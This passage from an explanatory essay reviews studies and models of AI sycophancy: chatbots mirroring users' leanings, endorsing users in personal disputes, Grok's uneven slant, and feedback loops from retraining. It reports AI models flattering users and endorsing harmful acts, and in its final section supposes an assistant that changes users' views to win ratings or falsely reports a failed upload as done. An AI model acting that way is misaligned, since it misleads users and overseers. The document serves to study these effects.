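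The subtraction also leaves out any effect of the ordinary chatbot's own slant. If the effect is proportional to the slant, the ordinary chatbot's 29-point slant widened the gap by about 0.18, and an impartial chatbot would have narrowed it by about 0.39 rather than 0.22. This is a rough guess, because the experiment did not include an impartial chatbot.

### Does "up" mean the same thing each time?

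A pooled change near zero doesn't show that the effects cancelled on any one question, because "up" means something different in each task, such as giving more to a stranger, putting more money into stocks or buying more milk than juice. Suppose a chatbot made everyone 0.2 more generous and also moved everyone 0.2 away from stocks and toward the safe savings account. Pooling the two tasks would give zero for both groups, even though the chatbot had moved everyone the same way on each question.

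Something like this may have happened. In most of the eight moral tasks, "up" means giving, cooperating or being honest. In the five financial tasks, "down" includes keeping money in savings and forecasting smaller gains on the stock market. The table shows the shifts relative to no chat for both kinds of task. For yes-or-no decisions, the figures measure how certain people were about which option was right, rather than which one they chose. The last column assumes that equal numbers of people leaned each way.

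| Tasks | Chatbot | People leaning up | People leaning down | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | Ordinary | +0.027 | +0.097 | +0.06 |
| Moral | More sycophantic | +0.137 | +0.060 | +0.10 |
| Financial | Ordinary | −0.173 | −0.023 | −0.10 |
| Financial | More sycophantic | −0.189 | −0.067 | −0.13 |

Both groups moved up in the moral tasks and down in the financial ones, so there was some net drift. But each group's shift has a standard error of 0.05 to 0.07, and only the largest shifts are clearly different from zero.

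Most of the drift also appeared with the ordinary chatbot, so it doesn't seem to come mainly from mirroring. By the same subtraction, the extra sycophancy changed the average by about +0.04 in the moral tasks and −0.03 in the financial ones, too little to distinguish from zero. A more likely source is the advice that the models tend to give everyone. The data editor of the Financial Times has argued that AIs move their users toward mainstream consensus and expert judgment, according to Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026). Such advice could bring two opposed groups closer together and, if the consensus lies to one side of their average, move that average too.

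Even the narrower categories mix different questions. The moral tasks include one about carbon offsets in which mislabelled buttons led people to treat "up" as caring less about the offset. Leaving that task out makes the overall narrowing slightly larger. Conlon and Schwardmann report the change in the gap for every task, but the two groups' separate movements only for each category of task. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether the pushes cancelled on the inflation law, the decision most like Ana and Ben's.

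The gap can also be misleading when most people lean the same way. Conlon and Schwardmann point out in a footnote that it may then grow while the population becomes less divided, or shrink while the population becomes more divided. Suppose 18 of 20 residents lean toward the bypass, nine of them at 0.6 and nine at 1.0, while the other two are at 0.4. The gap between the average supporter and the average opponent is 0.4. If talking with the assistant moves all the supporters to 1.0 and leaves the opponents at 0.4, the gap grows to 0.6, but the spread falls from 0.050 to 0.032 because nearly everyone now holds the same view. This was probably a minor problem in the experiment, since people split fairly evenly on most tasks.

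### Why a sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap

Conlon and Schwardmann think the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap because its useful information outweighed its flattery. The chatbot raised about five considerations supporting the user's view for every three opposing it. But people have probably already thought of the considerations that support their view, so the opposing ones may affect them more. Mild flattery might also make people more willing to listen, or they might discount it.

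One conversation shows how this could work. A participant was leaning toward taking on many counting jobs at 25 cents each. The ordinary chatbot agreed that more jobs would earn more money, but warned that repetitive work can feel longer than expected. When the participant mentioned that they couldn't back out later, the chatbot suggested choosing a number they were confident they could finish. The participant chose 10 of a possible 20 jobs.

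The best evidence for this explanation comes from the seven tasks with a right answer, where talking to the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. The gap also seemed to narrow more for people who had initially misunderstood the task (by 0.36, compared with 0.19 for everyone else), as we would expect if the chatbot was informing them, but that difference could be due to chance.

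Conlon and Schwardmann also take people's greater certainty about their choices as a sign of learning, but this is less convincing. In tasks without a right answer, certainty rose by 0.12 standard deviations with the ordinary chatbot and by 0.19 with the more sycophantic one. Yet the more sycophantic chatbot improved accuracy no more than the ordinary one did, and possibly less. People can evidently become more certain without becoming better informed, as they also did in the number puzzle in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*.

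More flattery widened the gap, which is evidence against the rival explanation that the sycophancy backfired because obvious flattery made people suspicious of their first idea. If that were the cause, more flattery should have narrowed the gap further.

Random noise could also have brought the groups together. Someone who has already chosen one end of a scale can only move toward the other end, so careless answers would look like moderation. This probably affected the three yes-or-no decisions. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced those choices with people's certainty about which option was right, the narrowing fell from about 0.21 to 0.13 but didn't disappear. Noise also can't explain why people became more accurate.

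The effect of extra time to think is harder to rule out. People without a chatbot went straight from their leaning to their decision, while the others spent three minutes discussing the decision with one. Conlon and Schwardmann respond that the gap didn't narrow more in tasks where people took longer, and that the change depended on what the chatbot said. So time wasn't the whole cause, but the pause alone could still account for some of the narrowing. The subtraction avoids this problem because both chatbots gave people the same pause.

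Only six of the 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed correctly predicted both that the sycophantic chatbot would narrow the gap and that sycophancy itself would tend to widen it. Most experts (82.3%) predicted that the chatbot would widen the gap, with similar proportions among economists and computer scientists. Most of those who predicted a narrowing expected the flattery to backfire.

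### Will chatbots become more sycophantic?

If ordinary sycophancy leaves room for useful advice but greater sycophancy cancels the advice's effect, it matters how sycophantic people's chatbots are. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their 60 opening messages, one for each leaning in each task, to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. About 65% of the models were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and all were less sycophantic than the more sycophantic one. Sycophancy showed no significant trend among models released since 2024. These comparisons use only each model's first reply, so they could miss models that become more sycophantic later in a conversation.

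Participants slightly preferred the ordinary chatbot to the more sycophantic one, so their preferences would give companies no reason to make chatbots more sycophantic. On five-point scales, they rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, and that choice sometimes determined which chatbot they got later. Using GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o made them about 5 points more likely to choose the chatbot again, so the model affected their choice more than the added sycophancy did.

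*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this because its participants consistently preferred sycophantic chatbots, but the alternative was a chatbot that challenged their beliefs. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that people were more willing to return to a sycophantic model than to a non-sycophantic one. All three results make sense if people dislike being challenged but gain little from more agreement than an ordinary chatbot already offers. Naveed and Fain's ratings suggested the same.

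Sycophancy could also do more harm outside the experiment if people sought advice mainly where it would polarize them. Conlon and Schwardmann therefore asked participants, before most decisions, whether they would rather discuss that decision or a later one with the chatbot. People more often wanted help with complex tasks and tasks with a right answer, and less often with moral ones. The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by about 0.20 whether or not people had wanted to discuss the decision.

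The narrowing was larger among people who used AI at least weekly (0.26) than among those who used it less (0.10). This is mildly reassuring about regular use, but it doesn't show that regular use protects anyone, because people who get useful advice from chatbots may use them more.

### Attitudes to gun control, abortion and immigration

Rathje and colleagues studied political attitudes instead of choices, in three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control, one with the default model, one with a version told to validate their views, and one with a version told to question them. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. Everyone rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it before and after the chat. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and extended the test to abortion, immigration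 and universal healthcare.

*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme by 2.68 percentage points and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. The challenging chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. GPT-4o without special instructions had no significant effect on extremity, although Rathje and colleagues had expected it to increase. Conlon and Schwardmann likewise write that, across all four political issues, standard models had no effect, while explicitly sycophantic or challenging ones sometimes did.

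A rise in average extremity doesn't show whether opinion drifted overall. The 2.68-point rise could come from supporters and opponents of gun control moving equally far in opposite directions, or from supporters alone moving twice as far, which would also raise overall support. PsyPost reports that the samples were politically fairly balanced, so the two sides could be compared, but the average change in extremity doesn't compare them. It is therefore weaker evidence of cancellation than Conlon and Schwardmann's subtraction.

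The finding that one-sided facts matter more than validation comes from the third experiment, in which 1,183 people talked to GPT-5, Claude or Gemini. Validating chatbots left people with more extreme attitudes than challenging ones did, but only when the chatbots provided facts. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly found that the proportion of supporting considerations was a better predictor of how much people polarized than the chatbot's overall agreement, and that flattery was the weakest predictor. In both studies, people seem to have responded more to the slant of the arguments than to praise.

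### Why the findings differ

In both studies, a chatbot told to be sycophantic moved people toward the views or choices they already favoured, compared with an ordinary chatbot. The ordinary chatbot brought Conlon and Schwardmann's participants closer together, but had no significant effect on the political attitudes that Rathje and colleagues measured.

The kind of question may explain much of this. Few people have a settled opinion on how many barrels of water a farmer should save for autumn, so three minutes of advice can easily tell them something new. But most Americans have heard the main arguments about gun control many times. If the ordinary chatbot has little new information to offer on that subject, the information does less to offset the chatbot's slant, and the two effects might roughly cancel. Conlon and Schwardmann expect sycophancy to have more influence on questions that involve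 people's identity or self-image. However, views on politics and technology are not always easy to shift. Conlon and Schwardmann report that a 2026 study by Sun and Wang found that sycophantic conversations left attitudes to self-driving cars largely unchanged.

The result also depends on whether researchers measure people's choices or their confidence. The more sycophantic chatbot left the gap in choices between people who leaned up and people who leaned down about where it would have been without a chat, but it widened the gap in confidence. People who leaned up became 0.066 standard deviations more confident that the right choice lay above the middle of the scale, and people who leaned down became 0.054 less confident of this. These shifts nearly cancel in the average but widen the gap by 0.12. The ordinary chatbot had no such effect. Conlon and Schwardmann's results on confidence therefore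 look much more like those of Rathje and colleagues than their results on choices do.

The studies also used different control groups. Conlon and Schwardmann's control group had no conversation, so their measured effect includes any effect of talking to a chatbot, whatever it says. A chat about pets controls for the conversation but not for time spent thinking about the question. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) used both kinds of control. It assigned 753 Democrats to ten minutes with a chatbot playing a Republican, a chat about whether cats or dogs are better, or the video game Space Invaders, and then asked how warmly they felt toward Republicans. This design can separate the effect of talking to a chatbot from the effect of what it says, but the study tested contact with an opponent, not mirroring.

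People can think by writing as well as by talking to a chatbot or another person. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) gave a comparison group a writing task instead of a political dialogue with GPT-5.1. The writers rated their mental effort at 6.41 out of 9, almost as high as the 7.02 reported by those who talked to the AI. A similar control would help show how much of the narrowing in Conlon and Schwardmann's study came from thinking a decision through.

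### When agreement unites and disagreement divides

Agreement may have a different effect when it comes from an apparent opponent. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) describes an experiment in which chatbots took the side of a political party and then agreed or disagreed with Democrats and Republicans. People would expect a chatbot from their own party to agree with them and one from the other party to disagree. Conversations that broke these expectations reduced polarization, which here includes feelings about the other party as well as positions on issues. If Ben heard a supporter of the bypass agree that the meadows matter, he might think better of Ana's side. A mirroring assistant that agreed with him would not give him that reason to, because it belongs to neither side.

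Disagreement doesn't always moderate people either. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked to chatbots that tried to persuade them by appealing to political values, and the chatbots shifted attitudes. From reading the conversations, the researchers concluded that people with moderate views were easier to convince, while those with more extreme views might become entrenched when a chatbot disagreed. This finding is exploratory, but it suggests that a chatbot that challenges users could bring some together and drive others apart, even though Rathje and colleagues found that challenges made attitudes less extreme on average.

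### What three-minute chats cannot show

Conlon and Schwardmann's participants discussed a given decision once, for no more than four minutes. A small effect from one chat could build up over many rounds, as it did for the simulated residents, fade by the next morning, or shrink with each repetition as the arguments became familiar. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, because nobody returned to a decision later.

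The chats also left out much of what happens when people seek advice for themselves. The chatbot knew only what participants wrote in their messages, whereas a commercial assistant may remember months of conversations. Participants knew that lively, relevant messages could earn them a bonus, and they could not look things up or ask a friend. A friend could weaken the influence of a mirroring assistant by disagreeing, or strengthen it if the friend's own assistant had pushed the friend the same way.

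Longer studies are beginning to appear. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues report five studies with 3,075 people, one of which followed a representative US sample for three weeks. They found that sycophantic AI changed how people approached their closest relationships. Three weeks is long enough for people to form a habit of confiding in a chatbot, a change that a single chat can't reveal. But this finding is about relationships rather than opinions, so we still don't know whether months of mirrored conversations about something like the bypass would move Ana and Ben equally far in opposite directions.

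## When does mirroring move a whole population one way?

The pushes on Ana and Ben cancel because the two lean opposite ways, the assistant backs them equally, and neither hears what it told the other. Real users often lean the same way. They may get unequal support, they talk to one another, and developers may train later models on what they write. Any of these can make mirroring move many users in the same direction without anyone choosing it, even though separate users who report their beliefs accurately would show no net drift.

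### Quarrels in which people favour themselves

Suppose the residents ask the assistant about their private quarrels instead of the bypass. One has fallen out with a sister, another with a flatmate. The quarrels are unrelated, but if most people think they behaved well, an assistant that mirrors them pushes nearly everyone toward believing they were right.

The main evidence comes from Cheng and colleagues, who published the final version of their study in *Science* in March 2026. They used three collections of text to measure how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do.

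| What the user wrote | Number of texts | Endorsed by people | Endorsed by models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for personal advice | 3,027 | 39% | 87% |
| Forum posts whose authors the forum had blamed | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements describing harmful, deceptive or illegal acts | 6,560 | Not measured | 47% |

According to the study's summary, the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often" than humans did. This must be a difference in percentage points, because the gap was 48 points on requests for advice and 51 on the forum posts. A relative increase of 49% would have taken the human rate for advice from 39% to only about 58%, but the models endorsed advice-seekers more than twice as often as people did.

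These rates cover only replies that took a clear stand, and most replies to the requests for advice didn't. In an earlier version of the study, Cheng and colleagues also reported rates across all replies. People explicitly endorsed the user about 12% of the time and GPT-5 about 39%, while two of the smaller models did so about as often as people.

Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effects of such endorsement. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute where the forum had blamed the poster, and read a reply that either took their side or blamed them. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how the sycophantic replies changed participants' ratings on seven-point scales, compared with the critical ones.

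| Experiment | "I was in the right" | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral tone | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Real conflict | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. After a critical reply, 75% of them apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one. Neither a friendly tone nor the label significantly changed the effect, although people trusted replies more when they thought a human had written them.

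People rated sycophantic replies 9–15% higher for quality, trusted their source 6–9% more, and said they were 13% more likely to return with similar questions. Some described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair. The effects were larger among people who considered the adviser more objective.

In the live chats, the sycophantic chatbot was compared with a critical one instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The size of the effects therefore reflects both being told you were right and being told you were wrong. No group went without advice, so we can't tell how far the sycophantic chatbot moved people from where they started. The sycophantic chatbot was not unrealistic, though, because when Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same conversations, both endorsed users at close to the same rate.

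The experiment is also weak evidence that people favor themselves. A rise of 1.04 points, or 25%, implies an average of about 4.2 after the critical chat, just above the midpoint of 4. So even after eight rounds with a chatbot that blamed them, participants on average still thought they were slightly more right than wrong.

### When both sides consult the assistant

Whether the assistant's pushes cancel out depends on which claim we average. Suppose Ana takes down one of Ben's posters against the bypass, and Ben calls her a vandal in front of the neighbours. Ana gives "Ana was in the right" a probability of 0.7, and Ben gives it 0.3. If the assistant moves each of them 0.1 further in the direction they already lean, as it did with the bypass, their average stays at 0.5. But their average for "I was in the right" rises from 0.7 to 0.8, because each has become surer of their own side.

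Some effects of mirroring go in the same direction for both people. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a 50% chance of apologizing, independently of each other, and the assistant lowers each chance to 40%. The chance that neither apologizes then rises from 25% to 36%. In a town with many such quarrels, more would last, even though the assistant favoured nobody.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, measured how often current assistants clear both sides of a conflict. They used 1,000 conflicts in which the forum had cleared the person posting. Each model judged the conflict once from that person's account and once from a version told by the person at fault, and it could answer only that the writer was or wasn't to blame. DeepSeek's model cleared both people in 82.3% of conflicts through its developer API, but in 43.0% on its public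 website. ChatGPT cleared both 24 percentage points more often on its website than through its API.

Ana and Ben would presumably use the website, so test results from the developers' interface could be badly wrong about what happens to them. The study doesn't show why the website and the interface differ. The forced choice between two verdicts also excludes replies that blame both people a little.

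The disturbance test can help tell whether "I was right" is a target or only a side effect of where people began. It would involve changing someone's mind and seeing whether the assistant changes it back. Suppose Ben's sister convinces him that he owes Ana an apology, and he mentions this to the assistant. If the assistant only mirrors him, it agrees, and the drift toward "I was right" was a side effect. But an assistant that comforts people who admit fault would tell Ben that he had every reason to be angry, pushing him back toward his old view. In that case, "I was right" behaves like a target. Cheng and colleagues measured people after a single exchange, so their experiments can't show whether it is a target or a side effect.

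### Unequal numbers and unequal mirroring

On a question like the bypass, where people do take both sides, the net drift depends on how many people are on each side and how far the assistant moves them. Let $s_+$ and $s_-$ be the shares of users who lean for and against, and let $d_+$ and $d_-$ be the average push on each group in the direction it already leans. The change in the average belief is

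$$\Delta m = s_+ d_+ - s_- d_-.$$

If 70% of residents favour the road and each conversation moves everyone 0.1 further toward their own side, the average rises by $0.7 \times 0.1 - 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.04$. If the town is evenly split but the assistant moves supporters up by 0.10 and opponents down by 0.06, the average rises by $0.5 \times 0.10 - 0.5 \times 0.06 = 0.02$. A difference in the size of the two groups can also offset a difference in how far each group moves. If 40% of people move up by 0.15 and 60% move down by 0.10, the average doesn't change.

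When one side is larger, mirroring can move the average view toward that side, but only up to a limit. Suppose 70% of users start at 0.6 and 30% at 0.4, which makes the average 0.54. If mirroring makes everyone certain of the side they began on, the average rises to 0.70 and stops there, because users' views have become firmer but nobody has switched sides.

Unequal strength is harder to foresee because it depends on the details of the product. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from the social network X, where users can press an "Explain this post" button to get three short pieces of context from Grok, xAI's model. The researchers reproduced the feature from its published instructions and had Grok explain 39 posts in favour of abortion rights and 39 against, five times each. Another model then judged which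 side each of the 1,170 resulting claims supported.

Grok tended to echo both kinds of post, but not equally. When a post was pro-choice, 35% of the claims supported it and 10% opposed it. When a post was pro-life, most of the claims supported it and only 4% opposed it. In the statistical model that Tsirtsis and colleagues fitted, Grok was 24 points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, and 4 points more likely to contradict a pro-choice post than a pro-life one. With equal numbers of each kind of post, the overall slant is half the sum of these differences:

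$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.24 + 0.04) = 0.14.$$

For every 100 claims, about 14 more would be pro-life than pro-choice. Tsirtsis and colleagues traced this to one of the four guidelines in the instructions, which called for challenging "mainstream narratives" and may not have been written with abortion in mind. Without that guideline, neither difference was statistically significant.

This is evidence that the feature echoes some views more than others, but not that it affects people unevenly, because nobody measured what readers believed afterwards. The feature also explains each post to readers who may not share its author's view. The evidence covers only 78 posts on one topic.

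There is less evidence that assistants mirror some groups of people more than others. Klem and Peters mention earlier studies in which models were particularly sycophantic toward users described as Hispanic, or behaved differently in Arabic and English. Their own results suggest that differences between products could also create an imbalance. Across four kinds of sycophancy in personal disputes, the rate on the public websites was 81.6% for ChatGPT and 57.4% for Gemini. If supporters of the bypass mostly used one product and opponents the other, the two sides might get different amounts of encouragement even if neither product treated them differently. However, the added sycophancy in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment moved people by similar amounts in both directions, so large imbalances may be uncommon in everyday decisions.

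Net drift from either kind of imbalance fails the disturbance test. If events cut support for the road from 70% to 30%, the same assistant pushes the average down instead of restoring the old majority. Even Grok's slant depends on who is posting. On the figures above, once about 70% of the posts were pro-choice, their weaker echoes would together outweigh the stronger echoes of the rest, and the overall slant would change sides. The average moves away from the balance point on either side of it.

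### Neighbours who talk to one another

So far the residents have influenced only themselves. Physicists have borrowed models of magnets and other materials to ask what happens when they also influence one another. In *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026), the starting point is a single user, whose belief $p$ in a claim becomes a number $H = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. This is zero when she is undecided, positive when she leans toward the claim and negative when she leans against it. If she has no prior bias either way, her belief changes according to

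$$\frac{dH}{dt} = aH - 2r\sinh H.$$

The term $aH$ is the assistant's push in the direction she already leans. Its strength $a$ is the product of how much the assistant echoes her and how much she responds to flattery. The other term is her own tendency to return to indecision, with $r$ setting its strength. Near indecision, $\sinh H$ is close to $H$, so the push is stronger whenever $a > 2r$. For large values, $\sinh H$ grows much faster than $H$, so the belief eventually stops moving.

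With $r = 0.5$ and $a = 1.5$, for instance, there are two stable resting points, at beliefs of about 0.83 and 0.17, and an unstable one at indecision. A user who starts near indecision will end at 0.83 or 0.17, depending on which way a small disturbance pushes her.

*Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) puts many such users in a network. Resident $i$ now obeys

$$\frac{dH_i}{dt} = h(H_i) + J\sum_j A_{ij}(H_j - H_i) + \text{noise},$$

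where $h$ describes her own thinking and her assistant's influence, $A_{ij}$ is 1 if she knows resident $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $J$ is the strength of conformity. The sum pulls her toward the people she knows.

Chance isn't needed to explain why the simulated society settles on the false side, because the published network isn't balanced. Its function $h$ includes different rates for drifting into and out of a false belief, plus a further bias from outside information. With the simulations' default settings, an undecided person moves toward the false belief even before neighbours have any influence. Solving the equation for one person with those settings gives a single resting point, at a belief of about 0.77. This differs from the "spontaneous symmetry breaking" in the paper's subtitle, which would mean that a balanced population tips to one side by chance.

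Without the tilt, if conformity is strong enough to hold everyone close together, the terms for neighbours cancel in the average, and the whole town follows the equation for a single user. With the same values of $r$ and $a$ as before, a tiny imbalance in the average doubles about every 1.4 units of time, and all ten thousand residents end near 0.83 or all end near 0.17, depending on chance. If the residents never spoke to one another, about half would settle at each point and the average would stay close to 0.5. With conformity, that balance would appear only across many such towns, with about half of the towns ending at each point.

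Conformity has to be strong for a whole population to move one way. Ghosh and colleagues found that their formula for the average worked poorly when they greatly weakened conformity or when the network consisted of tight local clusters. In a real town, the streets near the lorries and the streets near the meadows might well settle on opposite sides.

It also matters whether people pass on what an assistant has led them to believe. In *The Sycophancy Externality*, Konigsberg (2026) simulated a Bayesian user who talks to a sycophantic chatbot and then to a friend who takes her for an ordinary honest source. After ten rounds with a user who had just talked to a fully sycophantic chatbot, the friend's beliefs had shifted by about 10%. A user who suspected the chatbot of flattery almost never became deluded herself, but she still passed on 85–95% as much distortion as an unsuspecting user. Konigsberg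 attributes this to her views sounding moderate, which gave her friend no reason to doubt them. But his measure counts shifts in either direction as positive, so it shows that influence spreads, not that it moves a population one way.

A few stubborn people could decide which side a balanced town takes. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) gives an equation for groups of AI agents that tend to adopt the majority's opinion. If $m$ is the majority's lead, from −1 to 1, and the agents have no bias of their own, the group settles where

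$$m = \tanh(\beta m),$$

with $\beta$ measuring how strongly they conform. When $\beta = 1.5$, there are two stable outcomes, each with about 93% of the agents on one side. Adding agents who never change their minds shifts the balance, and once there are enough of them the opposing majority collapses. For $\beta = 1.5$, the equation puts that point at about one stubborn agent for every ten others. These are AI agents, and people may conform less readily, but the "teachers" in Ghosh and colleagues' network have a similar role. They are a few well-connected people who learn the truth, ignore their neighbours and eventually pull the rest out of the false belief.

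A balanced town that has tipped does pass the disturbance test. If a newspaper article lowers the average from 0.83 to 0.6, the assistant and the neighbours together push it back up to 0.83. If the article lowers it to 0.4, the town slides to 0.17 instead. The town therefore has two end states, like the two roots in Flint's program. They are much narrower than "everyone is certain of something", because nearly everyone must be certain of the same thing. The target is a property of the town and the assistant together, since the assistant's rule is to agree with whoever is asking, and it would have helped hold the town at 0.17 just as firmly.

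### A small bias that everyone receives

Tsirtsis and colleagues studied a way for AI to move average opinion that doesn't depend on mirroring. They asked nine language models to draft or polish social media posts on contested topics, with instructions to preserve the author's meaning. The edited posts usually stayed on the author's side but moved slightly in a common direction. For example, one of Google's Gemma models moved posts about feminism toward support whether the author was for or against it. On atheism, the models tended to move posts toward opposition.

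To see what such edits would do to a population, Tsirtsis and colleagues used a standard model of how opinions spread. Each person's next opinion is a mixture of their original opinion and the opinions they see others express:

$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda_i x_i(0) + (1-\lambda_i)\sum_j W_{ij}\, f(x_j(t)).$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is how stubbornly person $i$ holds to their original opinion, $W_{ij}$ is how much attention $i$ pays to $j$, and $f$ is how the AI changes an opinion before others read it. In the simplest version, $f(x) = kx + (1-k)\nu$ with $k$ between 0 and 1, so every post moves part of the way toward a fixed opinion $\nu$. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an invisible neighbour who always holds that opinion and whom everyone listens to.

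If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is balanced across the network, the final shift in the average is

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda + (1-\lambda)(1-k)} \times (1-k)(\nu - \bar{x}),$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the original average and the last part, $(1-k)(\nu - \bar{x})$, is the bias from editing everyone's post once. Suppose opinion starts at 0.5, the AI favours 0.8, $k$ is 0.9 and $\lambda$ is 0.3. A single round of editing adds 0.03, but the final shift is about 0.057, because people absorb the edited opinions, write new posts based on them and have those edited too. If people are less stubborn, with $\lambda = 0.1$, the shift is about 0.14. In simulations on a real network of roughly 80,000 Twitter users, where 60% of people used the AI, the final shift was up to 8.9 times as large as the bias from one edit.

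A mirroring editor fits the same equation if it exaggerates each post, moving it away from 0.5 instead of toward $\nu$. Let $f(x) = 0.5 + k(x - 0.5)$ with $k = 1.2$. If the town's average opinion starts at exactly 0.5, the exaggerations cancel and the average doesn't move. If it starts at 0.54 and $\lambda = 0.3$, it ends at about 0.575, provided no post reaches the end of the scale. So this editor nearly doubles the majority's initial lead, whereas the biased editor moves opinion toward 0.8 whichever side is ahead.

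The disturbance test can mislead in this model because people hold on to their original views, so opinions return to the same resting point after a temporary shock even without any AI. The AI changes where that resting point lies. A better test is to change the original views. The biased editor then still pulls everyone toward 0.8, so 0.8 behaves like a target, even if no one at the company intended it. The mirroring editor exaggerates whichever view is in the majority, so its effect on the average is a side effect.

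### Retraining on what users write

The assistant may still connect residents who never speak to one another, if its developers train later versions on text that users wrote with its help. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Tianyi Qiu and colleagues (2025) proposed that this creates a loop in which models learn people's beliefs from data, repeat them to users and then learn them again, now reinforced, from what the users write. They expected the loop to reduce the diversity of people's views and perhaps to lock in false ones.

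They supported the idea with a mathematical model, simulations in which language models played the people, and records of real users' conversations with GPT models. In the records, the diversity of what users wrote fell suddenly after the release of new GPT versions and stayed lower. The hypothesis predicts this, but the new versions may instead have attracted different users, or the same users may have turned to them for a narrower set of tasks. Opinions can also bunch together without their average moving, so a fall in diversity does not by itself show net drift.

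Suppose the invisible neighbour in the editing model has no fixed opinion and instead learns the town's current average each time the developers retrain the assistant. Then $\nu = \bar{x}$, and the bias $(1-k)(\nu - \bar{x})$ is zero. Everyone moves toward the average, so the spread of opinions shrinks but the average stays the same. The average moves only if the neighbour learns some other value.

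Mirroring can move a whole population one way when people on one side write more than people on the other. If 40% of residents favour the bypass but each write twice as much about it as the other residents, about 57% of the text is in favour. A model trained on that text would treat the minority's view as the more common one. It might still mirror residents who state an opinion, but anyone who asked without stating one would get an answer in favour of the bypass.

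Another way is for training to favour the most common answer over a representative mixture. Suppose 60% of the text supports the bypass, and in each generation a fifth of the writers have no view until they ask the assistant. If its answers to them match the text, 60% in favour and 40% against, the next generation's text has the same mixture. If it always gives the more common answer, all of the undecided writers come out in favour, and the share of supporting text rises to

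$$0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.68.$$

It reaches about 74% in the next generation and 96% after ten generations. The same small difference mattered for the residents who reported only the more likely claim, and for Kirby's language learners. If each generation learned from just 1,000 independent texts and copied their mixture faithfully, chance alone would take well over a thousand generations, on average, to eliminate one side.

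When the model gives the more common answer, the loop passes the disturbance test in the same way as the tipped town. If a campaign by Ben's friends reduces the supporting share of the text from 96% to 55%, the share climbs back over the following generations. If they reduce it to 45%, it falls toward zero. When the model copies the mixture faithfully, nothing restores the old share after a campaign, so any change in the average results from who happened to write.

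## Can training for approval lead a model to change its users?

Suppose Ana is undecided about the bypass. She gives most answers about it three stars out of five, because each one leaves out something she cares about. An assistant trained on ratings could earn higher ones by fitting its answers to her, for instance by covering both the lorries and the meadows. It could also earn them by changing her views. If a few conversations turned her into a firm supporter of the road, she would give five stars to almost any reply in favour of it.

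An assistant can also change what the user believes about the situation. If Ben asks it to file his objection with the council and the upload fails, it can still earn his thanks by telling him the objection went through.

Mirroring fits the answer to the user. It may make Ana more certain, as it did the simulated residents, but it would please her just as much if her beliefs never moved. An assistant that changes people in order to please them gives stronger evidence of a common target. The rule "give the answer that the user already favours" fully explains an assistant that agrees with everyone, but not one that tells Ana something unwelcome today and gets better ratings from her next week as a result. If that assistant made Ana certain that the road is good and Ben certain that it is bad, the fact that both had become easier to please would explain both changes.

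### Recommender systems and predictable people

People raised this worry about recommender systems before they raised it about chatbots. Recommender systems choose the posts, videos or articles that someone sees, often to get as many clicks as possible. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the best-known version of the argument in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* and in his 2021 Reith Lectures for the BBC. According to the New Statesman (2021), he said in the lectures that these systems learned to change users' minds so that their clicks became more predictable, although designers had expected the systems to show users more of what they already liked. He also said that people with more extreme preferences seemed to be more predictable.

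A little arithmetic shows why this could push people in opposite directions. Suppose a user clicks on an article in favour of the bypass with probability $p$ and on an article against it with probability $1-p$. A recommender that knows $p$ shows her the kind she prefers, and gets a click with probability

$$\max(p,\, 1-p).$$

If Ana is at 0.6 and Ben at 0.4, the recommender gets a click from each of them 60% of the time. Moving Ana to 0.9 and Ben to 0.1 raises the click rate for each of them to 90%, while the average of $p$ stays at 0.5.

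Russell's argument is therefore the kind of argument needed to solve the puzzle about mirroring. But simulations can check only its claim about incentives, not its claim about what real platforms have done.

### What simulated recommenders learned

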